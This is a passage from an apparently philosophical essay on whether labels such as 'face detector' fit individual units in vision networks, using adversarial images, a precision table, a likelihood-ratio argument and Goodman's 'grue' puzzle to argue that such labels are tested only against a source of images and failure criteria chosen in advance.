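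Firestone's premises are that systems face different constraints and that constraints can change behaviour without changing knowledge. Both are true, but they make it hard to show that a system lacks an ability, because someone can always suggest another constraint. As an example of a real lack, Firestone cited nine convolutional networks that had failed to learn whether two simple shapes were the same or different, in one case even after a million examples. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on all 23 problems of the test that included this task, and it reached high accuracy on every one with 28,000 examples. People need only a few examples, so they may still learn more efficiently, though they also start the test with a lifetime of visual experience.

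The distinction has limited use for single units. A class output can win because softmax constrains the network to favor some class. A hidden unit has no such constraint, and it holds no knowledge separate from its activation, so the test can't explain away a strong response to static. The knowledge, if there is any, is in the network as a whole, which may not use the unit's response.

### A unit that built images can always drive

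The three readings lead to different conclusions in the following case. Suppose a unit labelled "face detector" responds to 90% of photographs with a face and 0.1% of those without, but a search can turn any photograph without a face into an image that drives the unit above its threshold, while people still see no face in it.

The strict reading of "face detector" is false because the unit responds to things that are not faces. This was already true before anyone built an image to fool it. Among 100,000 photographs, 5,000 of which contain a face, the unit misses 500 faces and responds to 95 photographs that contain no face. Any one of those 95 is enough to refute the strict reading. The built images show that people can also produce such errors at will.

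Whether the statistical reading survives depends on how often the unit meets built images.

| Images the unit meets | Correct responses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 photographs | 4,500 | 95 | 97.9% |
| The same, plus 100 built images | 4,500 | 195 | 95.8% |
| The same, plus 100,000 built images | 4,500 | 100,095 | 4.3% |

"Face detector" is a good description of this unit in a program that sorts holiday pictures, but a bad description of the same unit at a security gate where attackers supply half the images. On this reading, the label describes the unit together with a source of images.

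The built image shows only that something other than a face can activate the unit, so it does not settle whether the label is correct on the functional reading. If later layers use the unit's activity as evidence of a face, the wrong response supports the label, as with the patient who saw a face when current passed through his face area. If they do not use it, the label is wrong on this reading, even though the unit almost never responds to photographs without faces.

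There is a further reason not to read much into the mere existence of such images. Evidence changes the odds that a label is good by the ratio

*P*(evidence | the label is good) / *P*(evidence | the label is bad).

If a thorough search can find a misleading image for nearly every unit, whether its label fits well or badly, then finding one hardly changes the odds that the label fits. Better evidence might come from how much a photograph has to be changed to mislead the unit, whether the changed image also activates similar units in other networks, and whether people see anything of the named object in it.

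### What would refute the narrower label

A critic may object that the words "on ordinary images" can rescue any label, because a defender can call an image unusual whenever the unit misfires. The objection is fair if the defender decides what is ordinary after seeing the result. Buckner recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue", which describes things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald fits "grue" as well as "green", but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds seen afterward. The label "face detector on the images where it has worked so far" has the same fault, since it fits every past observation but doesn't predict how the unit will respond to the next image.

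The remedy is to choose the source of images and define failure before the test. For example, a tester might choose photographs uploaded to a certain website and require a precision of at least 80% and a hit rate of at least 70%. Results on a fresh random sample could then refute the label. Firestone mentions a picture of an overturned school bus on a snowy road that a network classified as a snowplough. If the chosen source includes road accidents, this error counts against the "school bus" label, and nobody can exclude the picture afterwards for being odd.

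"Dog face" is also the wrong label for a unit if "snout" predicts the unit's activations more accurately on the same sample, even if the precision of "dog face" is fairly high. The kinds of errors matter as much as their number. A hundred false alarms on unrelated images may be chance, but a hundred on photographs of bears would show that the unit responds to something that bears and dogs share.

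Another way to test a label is to change the image in ways that shouldn't affect whether the label applies. A face is still a face in dim light, in a drawing or at the edge of the frame. The network that seemed to detect closed outlines failed when Funke and colleagues changed the thickness of the lines. Defenders of that label can't dismiss the failure by calling the images unusual, because thick outlines are as closed as thin ones.

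A defender of the label "dog-face detector" also can't dismiss the flowers that activated conv5_2 as unusual, because a flowered blanket in front of a webcam is an ordinary sight. The response is a false alarm, but it is only one example.
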